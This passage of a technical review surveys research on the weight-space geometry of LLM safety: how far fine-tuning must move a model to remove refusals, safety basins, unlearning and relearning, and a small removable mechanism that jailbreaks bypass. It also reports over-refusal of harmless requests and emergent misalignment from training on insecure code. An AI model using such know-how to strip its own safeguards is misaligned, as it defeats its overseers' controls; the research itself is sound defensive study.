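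Researchers should train the curve to minimise only the shared loss, which is the loss on ordinary text and harmless conversations, and should measure that loss on held-out text. They could then train two more curves under the same limit on shared loss, one that keeps refusals for as long as possible and one that loses them as early as possible. If these two curves stop refusing at points that are far apart, then the point where any single curve stops refusing depends more on how researchers searched for the curve than on the models.

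#### Measuring refusal

Researchers have measured refusal rates in the weights around chat models, for example in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), but the shape they find depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues found flat regions with sudden edges when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, and smooth slopes when they used likelihoods. The probability of a refusal can fall steadily while a refusal is still the model's most probable answer.

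Probability can show this decline. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines refusal probability as the total probability that a model gives to a fixed set $R$ of refusals,

$$P_{\text{ref}}(u;\theta)=\sum_{r\in R}p_\theta(r\mid u),$$

where $u$ is the request. During the early and middle phases of safety tuning, this measure reached about 10% for normal requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B. A test that looked only at the most probable answer would probably have missed it.

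A fixed list of refusals leaves out those worded differently, so the test also needs many sampled answers. If a model complies 1% of the time and gives one answer to each of 240 harmful requests, the test has a 9% chance of finding no compliance.

Compliance and harm also need separate scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scores models fine-tuned on Alpaca with one judge for harmful content and another for compliance. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the two scores often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall. This may be because a weak model can try to help with a harmful request without giving a useful answer.

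The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones into the later training of a Mistral model. Its attack success rate averaged 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but its refusals of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous rose by 53.4 points. Its scores on the new tasks barely changed.

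#### The shortest distance to failure

A curve leads to one chosen harmful model, and there may be a closer one. The more useful quantity is the distance from the safe model to the nearest competent model that fails to refuse:

$$d_{\text{fail}}=\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta-\theta_S\|\quad\text{such that}\quad P_{\text{ref}}(\theta)\le\tau,\quad C(\theta)\le C(\theta_S)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ is the average over the harmful requests, $\tau$ is the level at which refusal counts as having failed, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed rise in shared loss. The limit on shared loss matters because a model that has lost every ability is no use to an attacker. When Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that lowered scores fastest, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tested.

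Any successful attack that stays within the limit gives an upper bound on $d_{\text{fail}}$, and repeated attacks with a growing penalty on distance can lower it. A lower bound is much harder to obtain. Chen and colleagues adapted a theorem about models with random noise in their weights. Suppose that noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight leaves an average safety score of $p_0$, on a scale from 0 to 1. After any change $\Delta$ to the weights, the average score under the same noise is at least

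$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they found a score of at least 0.9 with $\sigma=0.003$. With those values, the bound drops to one half when the weights have moved by only 0.0038.

The noise moves a model with seven billion weights by about 250. So refusals survive a long step in a random direction, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a step that an attacker chooses. Standard optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate, so even one step at a rate of 0.00001 could move the model by about 0.8, some two hundred times the guaranteed distance. The true value of $d_{\text{fail}}$ lies between that guaranteed distance and the distance the best known attack moves the model.

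#### Controls

The most important control is a harmless behaviour that receives the same training. The researchers could teach another copy of the pre-trained model to refuse questions about beekeeping, with as many examples and updates as in the safety tuning, and continue until both kinds of refusal are equally probable. They would then try to remove the beekeeping refusals the same way they remove the safety refusals. Guo and colleagues made a related comparison with science questions, but that tested a skill rather than a refusal. The harmless topic should also be about as rare in the pre-training text as the dangerous one, because a model may answer questions more easily on a topic that appeared often in that text.

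O'Brien and colleagues have pre-trained models without the harmful data. Comparing one of these filtered models with an ordinary one would test whether the path can reveal a missing capability. Researchers would give both models the same refusal training and then the same attack. Both might stop refusing after their weights had moved a similar distance, but the filtered model would have to learn the subject before it could give competent harmful answers, and that learning should move its weights much further.

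Some of the change could also come from the training procedure. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado addressed a similar problem by adding a run that used the same batches and 1,032 updates as their safety methods, but without the safety losses. Their original plain run used only 936 updates and grouped its data differently. The equivalent here is a harmless fine-tuning run that matches the attack in batches, updates and learning rate. The backdoor experiment suggests another control, a curve between two safe models.

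#### Results for and against

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests fail much closer to the safe model than beekeeping refusals do | Safety tuning is unusually shallow in the sense of distance |
| Both kinds of refusal fail at about the same distance | Fine-tuning is easy to undo in general, and safety is not special |
| The attack keeps the shared loss low and removes refusals close to the shortest known distance | Training follows a short low-loss route, as the hypothesis requires |
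| The attack crosses a barrier even though a low-loss curve exists | The curve doesn't explain how the attack works |
| Refusals also vanish in the middle of a curve between two safe models | Curves lose refusals because their loss doesn't include them |
| The filtered and ordinary models give similar curves and distances, even to competent harmful models | The path can't show whether a dangerous capability is still there |

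If the distance to failure measures shallowness, it should also predict how much harmful training other models can withstand. Researchers could test this on about twenty models by dividing each model's distance by the distance for the harmless control, then comparing the result with the number of updates a fresh attack needs. Some correlation would be almost automatic, because an attack with steps of similar size needs more of them to go further. Estimating the distance takes considerable computation, so it would be worthwhile only if it predicted resistance better than a measure that needs less, such as the fall in refusal probability after the first five updates.

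## What has been found along paths between models made to forget?

Cheng and Amiri trained curves between language models that had each unlearned part of their training data. Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch on only the retain set. Retraining a large model for every removal request would take too much compute, so researchers use shorter fine-tuning runs to approximate that result.

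*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as making a system forget specific knowledge or behaviours while keeping its performance on unrelated tasks the same. Safety tuning similarly aims to stop harmful answers without changing the model's other behaviour.

Unlearning and safety training can also be reversed in similar ways. Further training can bring back forgotten material, which is called relearning, much as fine-tuning can remove refusals. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods with ordinary safety training on the same model and the same dangerous subjects. A little fine-tuning on unrelated text raised accuracy on biology questions from about 30% to 61.6% and 52.7% for the two unlearned models, and from 27.9% to 57.0% for the safety-trained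 one. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

### Two losses along one curve

Cheng and Amiri start from one original model and unlearn the same data from it twice, with different random seeds or training settings. Let $L_R$ be the loss on the retain set and $L_F$ the loss on the forget set. A curve $\phi$ connects the two unlearned models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, if for every $t$ from 0 to 1

$$L_R(\phi(t))\le (1-t)L_R(\theta_1)+tL_R(\theta_2),$$
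$$L_F(\phi(t))\ge (1-t)L_F(\theta_1)+tL_F(\theta_2).$$

Suppose the two models have retain losses of 1.0 and 1.2 and forget losses of 5 and 6. If there is no barrier, the retain loss halfway along the curve is at most 1.1 and the forget loss is at least 5.5. A barrier can therefore be a rise in retain loss or a drop in forget loss, where the forgotten material comes back.

The definition compares each point on the curve only with its endpoints. If both unlearning runs failed, the forget loss is low at both endpoints, and a curve of models that failed equally still meets the conditions.

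Cheng and Amiri used three language benchmarks. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers, so that nothing about them could already be in a model's pre-training data. The model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. In MUSE, the model must forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests dangerous knowledge with four-choice questions.

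They compared five unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect other abilities. GradDiff adds that protection by minimising $L_R-L_F$. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forgotten text less probable than it was under the original model. If $r$ is the new probability divided by the old one, its loss is the average of

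$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The push weakens as $r$ approaches zero, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing however improbable the text has become. SimNPO is a later variant of NPO. The fifth method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject.

For each pair of unlearned models, Cheng and Amiri examined straight lines and trained quadratic curves of the kind Garipov and colleagues used. At 16 evenly spaced points on each path, they measured benchmark scores rather than the two losses in the definition.

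### Flat curves between models that forgot little

When the two models differed only in their random seeds, the curves were often smooth. On MUSE, recall of the forgotten text stayed low and knowledge of the retained material stayed high all along the NPO and SimNPO curves. Some curves for gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU were just as smooth, but they connected models that had unlearned badly.

Cheng and Amiri compared curves by measuring how much worse the forget-set scores got along each curve than at its worse end. They averaged this difference over several scores, and the table gives its largest value for models with one, three and eight billion weights.

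| Share of data forgotten | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Barriers shrink as models grow, much as they did for wider image networks. They also shrink as the forget set grows. Cheng and Amiri report that the smoother curves came with worse unlearning, so the smaller barriers don't show that large models have one broad region of successful forgetting. They measure the barrier from the worse end of the path, so if unlearning went badly there, the score has little room to get worse. If the model at that end still answers 90% of the questions it was meant to forget, its score can get at most 10 points worse along the path.

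The benchmark may also contribute. One percent of TOFU is two authors, or 40 questions, and ten percent is 400 questions. Scores on 40 questions are noisier, which tends to raise the largest of 16 values. One of the scores is a p-value from a test of whether the model differs from one that never saw the forgotten authors. With 400 questions, the test detects smaller differences, so the p-value could stay near zero along the whole curve and look perfectly flat.

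Cheng and Amiri also propose smoothness as a measure of how hard a forget set is to unlearn. The maximum barrier was 10.3 for an easy set, 18.1 for the default set and 18.5 for a hard set. These results fit poorly with the table above, where forgetting more data was harder but gave lower barriers. A low barrier can evidently mean either that unlearning was easy or that it failed.

The barrier also depended on the training procedure. Some models used curriculum learning, which presents examples in a planned order, and others used second-order optimisation, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. Averaged across experiments, the maximum barrier was 3.0 between two ordinarily trained models, and 2.2 or 1.2 when both models used the same one of these procedures. It rose to 8.8 when only one model used curriculum learning and to 8.1 when only one used second-order optimisation.

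Cheng and Amiri conclude that mixed pairs probably lie in separate, disconnected regions. The barriers don't establish this, because a search limited to paths with one bend may miss a path with lower loss. In some of their image and text classification tests, curved paths also connected models trained with a curriculum to models trained without one, and little or no forgetting was lost along the way.

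### One curve, opposite privacy failures

Along a curve between two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU, recall of the forgotten text and knowledge of the retained articles hardly changed, but a score for privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. This is the clearest warning for safety research, because a path can look smooth on some measures while another varies widely.

The leakage score tests whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was once in the training data. The attack uses the model's loss to separate forgotten texts from texts that the model never saw. Its success is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of such texts in the right order. Lee and colleagues compare this with the AUC for a retrained model:

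$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

An attacker usually gets an AUC of about 0.5 on a retrained model, which is no better than chance. With that baseline, the score as a percentage is −100 for an AUC of 0 and +100 for an AUC of 1. Both scores are failures, because an attacker who is always wrong can reverse every guess. At −100 the model still assigns the forgotten text too high a probability, and at +100 it assigns a probability so low that the text stands out.

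Cheng and Amiri interpret the swing as a mixture of leaky and robust models. The two extremes are equally leaky, but the curve probably passes through some models that score near zero, which means the attack fails on them. A developer who checked only recall and retained knowledge couldn't tell these models apart.

### Back towards the original model

The curves described so far all join two unlearned models, so they are most like a curve between two safe chat models. A path from an unlearned model to the original, which still has the unwanted knowledge, would be closer to a path from safe to harmful. Cheng and Amiri examined only the straight line between this pair and did not train a curve.

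Models along that line behaved almost like the original for much of the way, and then forgetting set in over a short stretch. On MUSE, they lost the ability to continue a passage word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as "first suppress, then unlearn". A test that looks only for copied passages would therefore indicate forgetting while the model could still answer questions about them.

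Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, retrained NPO models on some of the forgotten MUSE text and found that word-for-word recall changed more than the ability to answer questions. If relearning followed the straight line back, question answering should return first and word-for-word recall later. The result gives some reason to doubt that it does, although one score may have had more room to rise than the other, and the models were not the same as Cheng and Amiri's.

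In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues directly linked the straight line between models' weights to relearning, though in image classifiers. They made networks forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes, after which accuracy on those pictures was around 50%. Fine-tuning the networks on only the retained images then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A network retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at around 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered knowledge must have survived in the unlearned networks' weights.

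The networks that relearned easily had no barrier on the straight line back to the original, and their weights had moved only a short distance. The retrained network had a barrier. Distance predicted relearning better than barriers did, although these results seem to support the idea that forgetting is fragile without a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the barrier-building method of Lubana and colleagues. It produced a larger barrier than other methods but left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights far away.

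For safety tuning, this favours measuring distance rather than barriers. But the networks that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so what looks like resistance may just be damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same problem in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, where some models recovered little forgotten knowledge because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

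### Does averaging along the curve help?

Cheng and Amiri also used their curves to build a more robust model. They averaged the weights at both ends of a curve between two NPO models and at three evenly spaced points in between. On WMDP, the original model answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, an NPO model 24.1% and the averaged model 21.5%.

Guessing among four answers scores 25%, so the NPO model had already reached the level of complete ignorance. They present the averaged model's lower score of 21.5% as better unlearning, but it may mean that the model favours a letter that is less often correct, or that it avoids right answers, and neither would show that it retains less knowledge.

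When Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, the forgotten knowledge soon returned in the ordinary NPO model but much less in the averaged one. They attribute this to a smoother loss landscape, but they did not compare the averaged model with one averaged without the curve.

Such a comparison matters because the curve contributes rather little to the average. Let $\beta$ now be the bend of the curve. If the three points lie at $t=\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$, adding up the five sets of weights gives

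$$\bar\theta=\tfrac38\,\theta_1+\tfrac14\,\beta+\tfrac38\,\theta_2.$$

Three quarters of this model comes from the two ends and one quarter from the bend. A plain average of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ might do as well, and it would need no curve training.

Fan and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They averaged weights from successive stages of a single NPO run and did not use a connecting curve. They also tried sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after relearning on different numbers of forgotten examples. Lower accuracy is better, down to 25%.

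| Method | Before | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| NPO with averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 |

Averaging alone gave most of the protection when the attack used 20 examples, but very little when it used 60. The averaged model scored 46% on general knowledge, compared with 44% for plain NPO, so the protection didn't come from damaging the model. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Cheng and Amiri's, because their attack used no forgotten material.

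The results suggest that some protection is possible without a connecting curve. Averaging the weights also made the loss flatter around the model, so the results don't show whether the protection came from the averaging itself or from the flatness. Sharpness-aware training helped without averaging, which suggests that flatness can contribute by itself. To find out what the curve adds, researchers would need to attack both Cheng and Amiri's averaged model and a plain average of the curve's two endpoints, and check that the two models are equally competent and equally far from the original.

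### Forgotten facts and refused requests

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, whereas safety tuning may leave it in place. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values depend on its broader knowledge, so removing selected facts can't reliably correct those values.

How much this difference matters depends on the method. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an experiment on the language model Yi-6B in which unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to zero, and relearning restored it to 78.2%. That looks much more like a hidden ability than a missing one. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), by contrast, a model that had forgotten five topics was trained for 1,000 steps on two of them. It then answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

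The comparison with refusals therefore works best for unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place. NPO and RMU, two of the unlearning methods in Cheng and Amiri's curve experiments, seem to leave it in place, since Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy from both without reteaching the subject.

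## What surrounds a safety-tuned model in weight space?

The paths described so far run between two chosen models. Researchers have also studied the region around a single safety-tuned model by shifting its weights in many directions and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. A chat model can keep refusing after a large random change to all of its weights, yet fine-tuning can remove its refusals with a much smaller change.

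### Random steps from a chat model

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* maps refusals around four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which started from Llama-2's pre-trained weights. The method takes a step of size $\alpha$ from the model's weights $\theta$ in some direction $\hat d$ and measures

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\hat d),$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. The direction can lead towards another model or be random.

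A random direction begins as an independent random number for every weight. Left like that, the same step could be trivial for a layer with large weights and ruinous for a layer with small ones. The method therefore rescales the direction in each layer $i$ to the length of that layer's weights:

$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length.

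In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its starting level for some distance and then jumped. The paper calls the flat, safe region around the model a safety basin. The basin's width and depth differed between models, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Maps over two random directions at once had the same flat floor and steep sides. The edges may be less abrupt than they look, because each map has only about 20 measurements between $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, or one every 0.05.

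The paper also measures the attack success rate along the straight line between the weights of the pre-trained Llama-2 and those of its chat version. The rate was far lower at the chat end and stayed equally low for some distance around the chat model. So the safe region extends part of the way back towards the pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

### What the test counts as a refusal

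These maps depend on a simple test that checks responses for stock refusal phrases, and it can be wrong in both directions. When the pre-trained Llama-2 was prompted in the chat version's format, it often repeated its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and the test counted words in those instructions as a refusal. At $\alpha=\pm0.5$, Llama-2-7B-chat produced gibberish, which the test probably counted as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrases.

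Llama-2 can lose its refusals without a general breakdown. Its perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until $|\alpha|$ passed about 0.4. At $\alpha=-0.25$ the model solved a short budgeting problem and also agreed to a harmful request. At $\alpha=0.25$ it still refused the request but failed the budgeting problem. These are single examples, and the compliant answer is weak evidence of a dangerous ability because it opened with vague advice about identifying people's needs. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, gave a similar map, as did a second set of prompts based on companies' usage policies.

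The paper argues that the basin shape is unique to safety, because Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually along the same random line. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to how the answers were scored. They found flat regions for general knowledge, maths and coding too when they scored generated answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores stayed at 0.84 for maths and 0.76 for general knowledge until the random noise in each weight reached a standard deviation of 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.54 when the standard deviation was 0.0045, and to zero when it was 0.006.

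Flat regions are therefore a general property of these models, and their width depends on the model and the ability being tested. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had no clear flat region, while the 32-billion-weight model had regions nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model. In the Mistral model that Chen and colleagues tested, the flat region for safety was much narrower than the one for general knowledge.

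Chen and colleagues gave the same harmful request to nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B inside the safe region. Each copy always chose the most probable next word. The wording of the answers varied, but every copy refused.

### The VISAGE score

To compare models by a single number, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* introduces a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,a)}\left[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\right]\quad\text{over points where } S(\alpha)<S_{\max}.$$

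Here $S_{\max}$ is 100%, the highest possible attack success rate, $a$ is 0.5, and a higher score means a safer model. The published scores are averages over three random directions, which gave nearly the same result as eight.

The condition on the right makes a big difference. Points where every attack succeeds drop out of the average, so the score mainly measures how deep the safe region is and says little about its width. Suppose the attack success rate is 0 at nine sampled points, 50% at the two points on the edges, and 100% everywhere else. The score is

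$$\frac{9\times100+2\times50}{11}\approx 91.$$

A region with only three points on the floor instead of nine is much narrower but still scores 80. If the sides were vertical, both regions would score 100. The paper describes the score as an average depth and suggests width as a separate measure for future work. Width seems more relevant to fine-tuning, which moves the weights sideways.

To test whether VISAGE predicts vulnerability, the paper fine-tunes two models on harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates (in %) on 520 AdvBench requests.

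| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

When the researchers added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate stayed at about 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

Vicuna lost more of its refusals than the other model at every stage, as its lower score predicts, but the gap was only 4.0 percentage points after ten examples and 1.3 after a hundred. With only two models, a score with no predictive value would get the order right half the time. Vicuna's score is also uncertain, since the paper reports it as 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another.

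Another comparison goes against the prediction from VISAGE, which ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct as safer than Llama-2-7B-chat. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on 1,000 examples, 90% of them news articles to classify and 10% harmful. Afterwards, 73.6% of Llama-3's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of Llama-2's. The experiments differ, since Yang and colleagues used LoRA and a different judge of safety, but a score meant to work for any fine-tuning data should still rank the models correctly.

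Llama-3 has no system prompt of its own, so the ranking used Llama-2's, which explicitly asks for safe answers. This also contributed to Llama-3's high rank. The next table shows how much the score depends on the prompt.

| Model | Own prompt | No prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
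| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Llama-2's system prompt gave every model a higher score than no prompt, although two models scored higher with their own. Each model's weights stayed the same across prompts, so the safe region depends on both the weights and the prompt. Any measured distance from a model to the point where its refusals fail applies only to the prompt used in the test. Without a system prompt, the older Vicuna was more vulnerable at its original weights than after a slight random change to them.

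Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, showed a similar pattern. Four of the six tested on Llama-2 worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some copies with slightly altered weights. Six prompts are too few to measure this well, but the result makes sense if the prompts exploit details of the original model's exact weights.

### A long random step and a short trained one

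Chen and colleagues measured several changes to Qwen2.5-7B in the same units, so random noise and fine-tuning can be compared directly. The noise used in their theorem, shown in the last row, leaves refusals largely intact.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Share of the random distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
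| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Difference from its own pre-trained version | 26.0 | 10% |
| Difference from an official further-tuned version | 152 | 61% |
| Random noise | 251 | 100% |

The harmful run moved the weights about 3,500 times less than the noise did. Chen and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for this exact run, so it is unclear how many refusals the model had lost by then. They do report that refusals collapsed quickly as the weights moved in the direction of such a run.

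They also don't express these distances as shares of the model's length (its distance from zero in weight space), but another of their measurements allows a rough estimate. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 1,821 apart. The distance between two models can't exceed the sum of their lengths, so at least one of these models has a length of 910 or more. If Qwen2.5-7B is at least that long, the harmful run changed its weights by less than 0.01% of their length, and the random noise changed them by at most 28%.

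The pre-trained version, which has not been through chat and safety tuning, lies only 26 from the safety-tuned model (fourth row of the table). That is about a tenth of the random distance, so the random distance can't be the radius of a ball in which every model is safe. Chen and colleagues describe all the usual fine-tuning runs as lying inside the basin, because those runs move the weights less than 251. By that standard the harmful run is also deep inside the basin, so a short distance alone doesn't make fine-tuning safe.

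The apparent contradiction disappears once we ask how far each change moves the weights in the direction that matters. Suppose that refusal depends mostly on the weights' position along one direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1. A random change $\Delta$ spreads its length over all $n$ dimensions, so its typical movement along $u$ is only

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot\Delta)^2\right]}=\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

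When $n$ is seven billion, a random step of length 251 moves the weights about 0.003 along $u$, the only direction that matters here. A fine-tuning run that went straight along $u$ would move them 0.071 in that direction, about 24 times as far, even though its step is much shorter overall.

In this simple model, a random change to the weights has to be about 84,000 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to move them equally far along $u$. Real fine-tuning won't be perfectly aimed, and refusal surely depends on more than one direction. But the gap is so large that imperfectly aimed fine-tuning can still move the weights much farther along $u$ than a random change of the same length.

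Sampling more random directions would not find the dangerous one. A random direction's cosine with $u$ has a standard deviation of about 0.000012, so even a cosine of 0.001 would be 84 standard deviations from the mean. Random maps therefore show how noise affects a model but provide almost no information about the distance to the nearest harmful model.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* saved Llama-2's weights after each pass through 100 harmful examples and placed them on the line from the original weights to the final ones. The paper concludes that fine-tuning breaks safety by moving the model out of the basin. That is true by definition, because the basin consists of the weights at which the model still refuses. The basin therefore doesn't explain why its edge is so close in the direction that training moves the weights.

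### Directions with unequal room

Maps along random directions also don't show how much the width of the safe region varies with direction. Chen and colleagues followed three fine-tuning directions from Qwen2.5-7B. The safe region was about as wide along the line to the official further-tuned version as in random directions. It was narrower along the direction of a run on Alpaca, and refusals failed soonest along the AdvBench direction.

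Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights of three models in each of two directions while keeping the model safe. The alignment direction was the chat model's weights minus those of its unaligned version. They got the harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
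| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The paper doesn't state the units, so the ratios are more informative than the separate values. They support the description of the safe region as a narrow corridor. The corridor must end somewhere, because a full step backwards along the alignment direction reaches the unaligned model.

Yang and colleagues also found that harmful updates to Llama-2 were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. The average cosine was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as evidence that moving away from the alignment direction is what damages safety. But random directions are nearly perpendicular to it too, and a model can go a long way in those without losing its refusals. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is perpendicular to any given one, so this property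 can't single out the harmful ones. (The figure for random directions is itself puzzling. Over seven billion weights a typical value would be about 0.00001, so the calculation presumably used much smaller pieces of the model.)

The small cosine shows that harmful fine-tuning does not reverse the whole change from the unaligned model to the chat model, which would give a cosine close to −1. It might still reverse the part of the tuning that taught refusal, because the alignment direction contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to hold a conversation. If refusal made up a thousandth of that change by length, reversing exactly that part would give a cosine of only −0.001.

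Chen and colleagues use unequal widths to explain emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, models trained to insert security flaws into code without telling the user went on to give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code did not. Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which each dataset initially pushes the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, then moved the weights in both directions. General knowledge survived about equally far in each, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure-code direction.

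This shows how a model can lose its safety and stay capable, since moving the weights in one direction can take them out of the safe region long before the model loses its general knowledge. It doesn't explain why training on flawed code pushes the weights towards a narrow part of the safe region. AdvBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment shows up in answers to harmless questions, so a model may lose one kind of safety without losing the other.

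A harmful model can also stay close to the original in its outputs. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this closeness with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. On harmful requests it was 0.18 after a supervised attack and 0.03 after a reinforcement learning attack, and on ordinary prompts it was 0.13 and 0.02. These figures measure changes in the models' outputs, so we can't infer from them which attack moved the weights further.

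### A small change that reacts to unsafe requests

If a short, well-aimed step can remove refusals, safety tuning may have added a small change that such a step can disable. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* describes a candidate for that change. Most of its experiments use a small transformer trained on an artificial language, in which every input combines a task with something to perform it on. Some combinations are unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but unsafe with "bomb". Safety tuning taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty output.

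The researchers compared the weights of the feed-forward layers before and after safety tuning. If a layer has weights $W$ and receives the input $a$, the tuning changes its output to

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+\Delta W a.$$

The extra term $\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could hardly produce by itself. A layer with two inputs and two outputs can illustrate both properties:

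$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $(1,0)$ is a safe input and $(0,1)$ an unsafe one. Before safety tuning, the layer maps both to $(1,0)$. Afterwards, the safe input still gives $(1,0)$, but the unsafe one gives $(1,0.1)$. The second coordinate of the output was always zero before tuning, so later layers can use any nonzero value there to trigger a refusal. An attacker can remove this signal by changing a single weight by 0.1. Random noise spreads over all the weights, so it would have to be much larger overall to have the same effect.

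In the small model, unsafe inputs produced activations that clustered separately from those of safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks hardly triggered the extra term, and their activations resembled those of safe inputs. The safety mechanism was still in the weights, but these inputs bypassed it.

The researchers checked parts of this on Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The two kinds of instruction formed separate clusters in the deeper layers of the chat models. The clusters moved steadily apart along the straight line from the pre-trained Llama-2 to its chat version, and continued to do so when the researchers extended the line to one and a half times its length. This test didn't measure refusals. Clearer separation might make refusing easier, but a model can distinguish unsafe requests and still answer them.

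The small model's results do include refusals. Moving past the safety-tuned weights made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs, but only for the simplest of the three tuning methods. There was no barrier along the straight lines between models tuned by different methods, as we would expect of networks with a shared training history.

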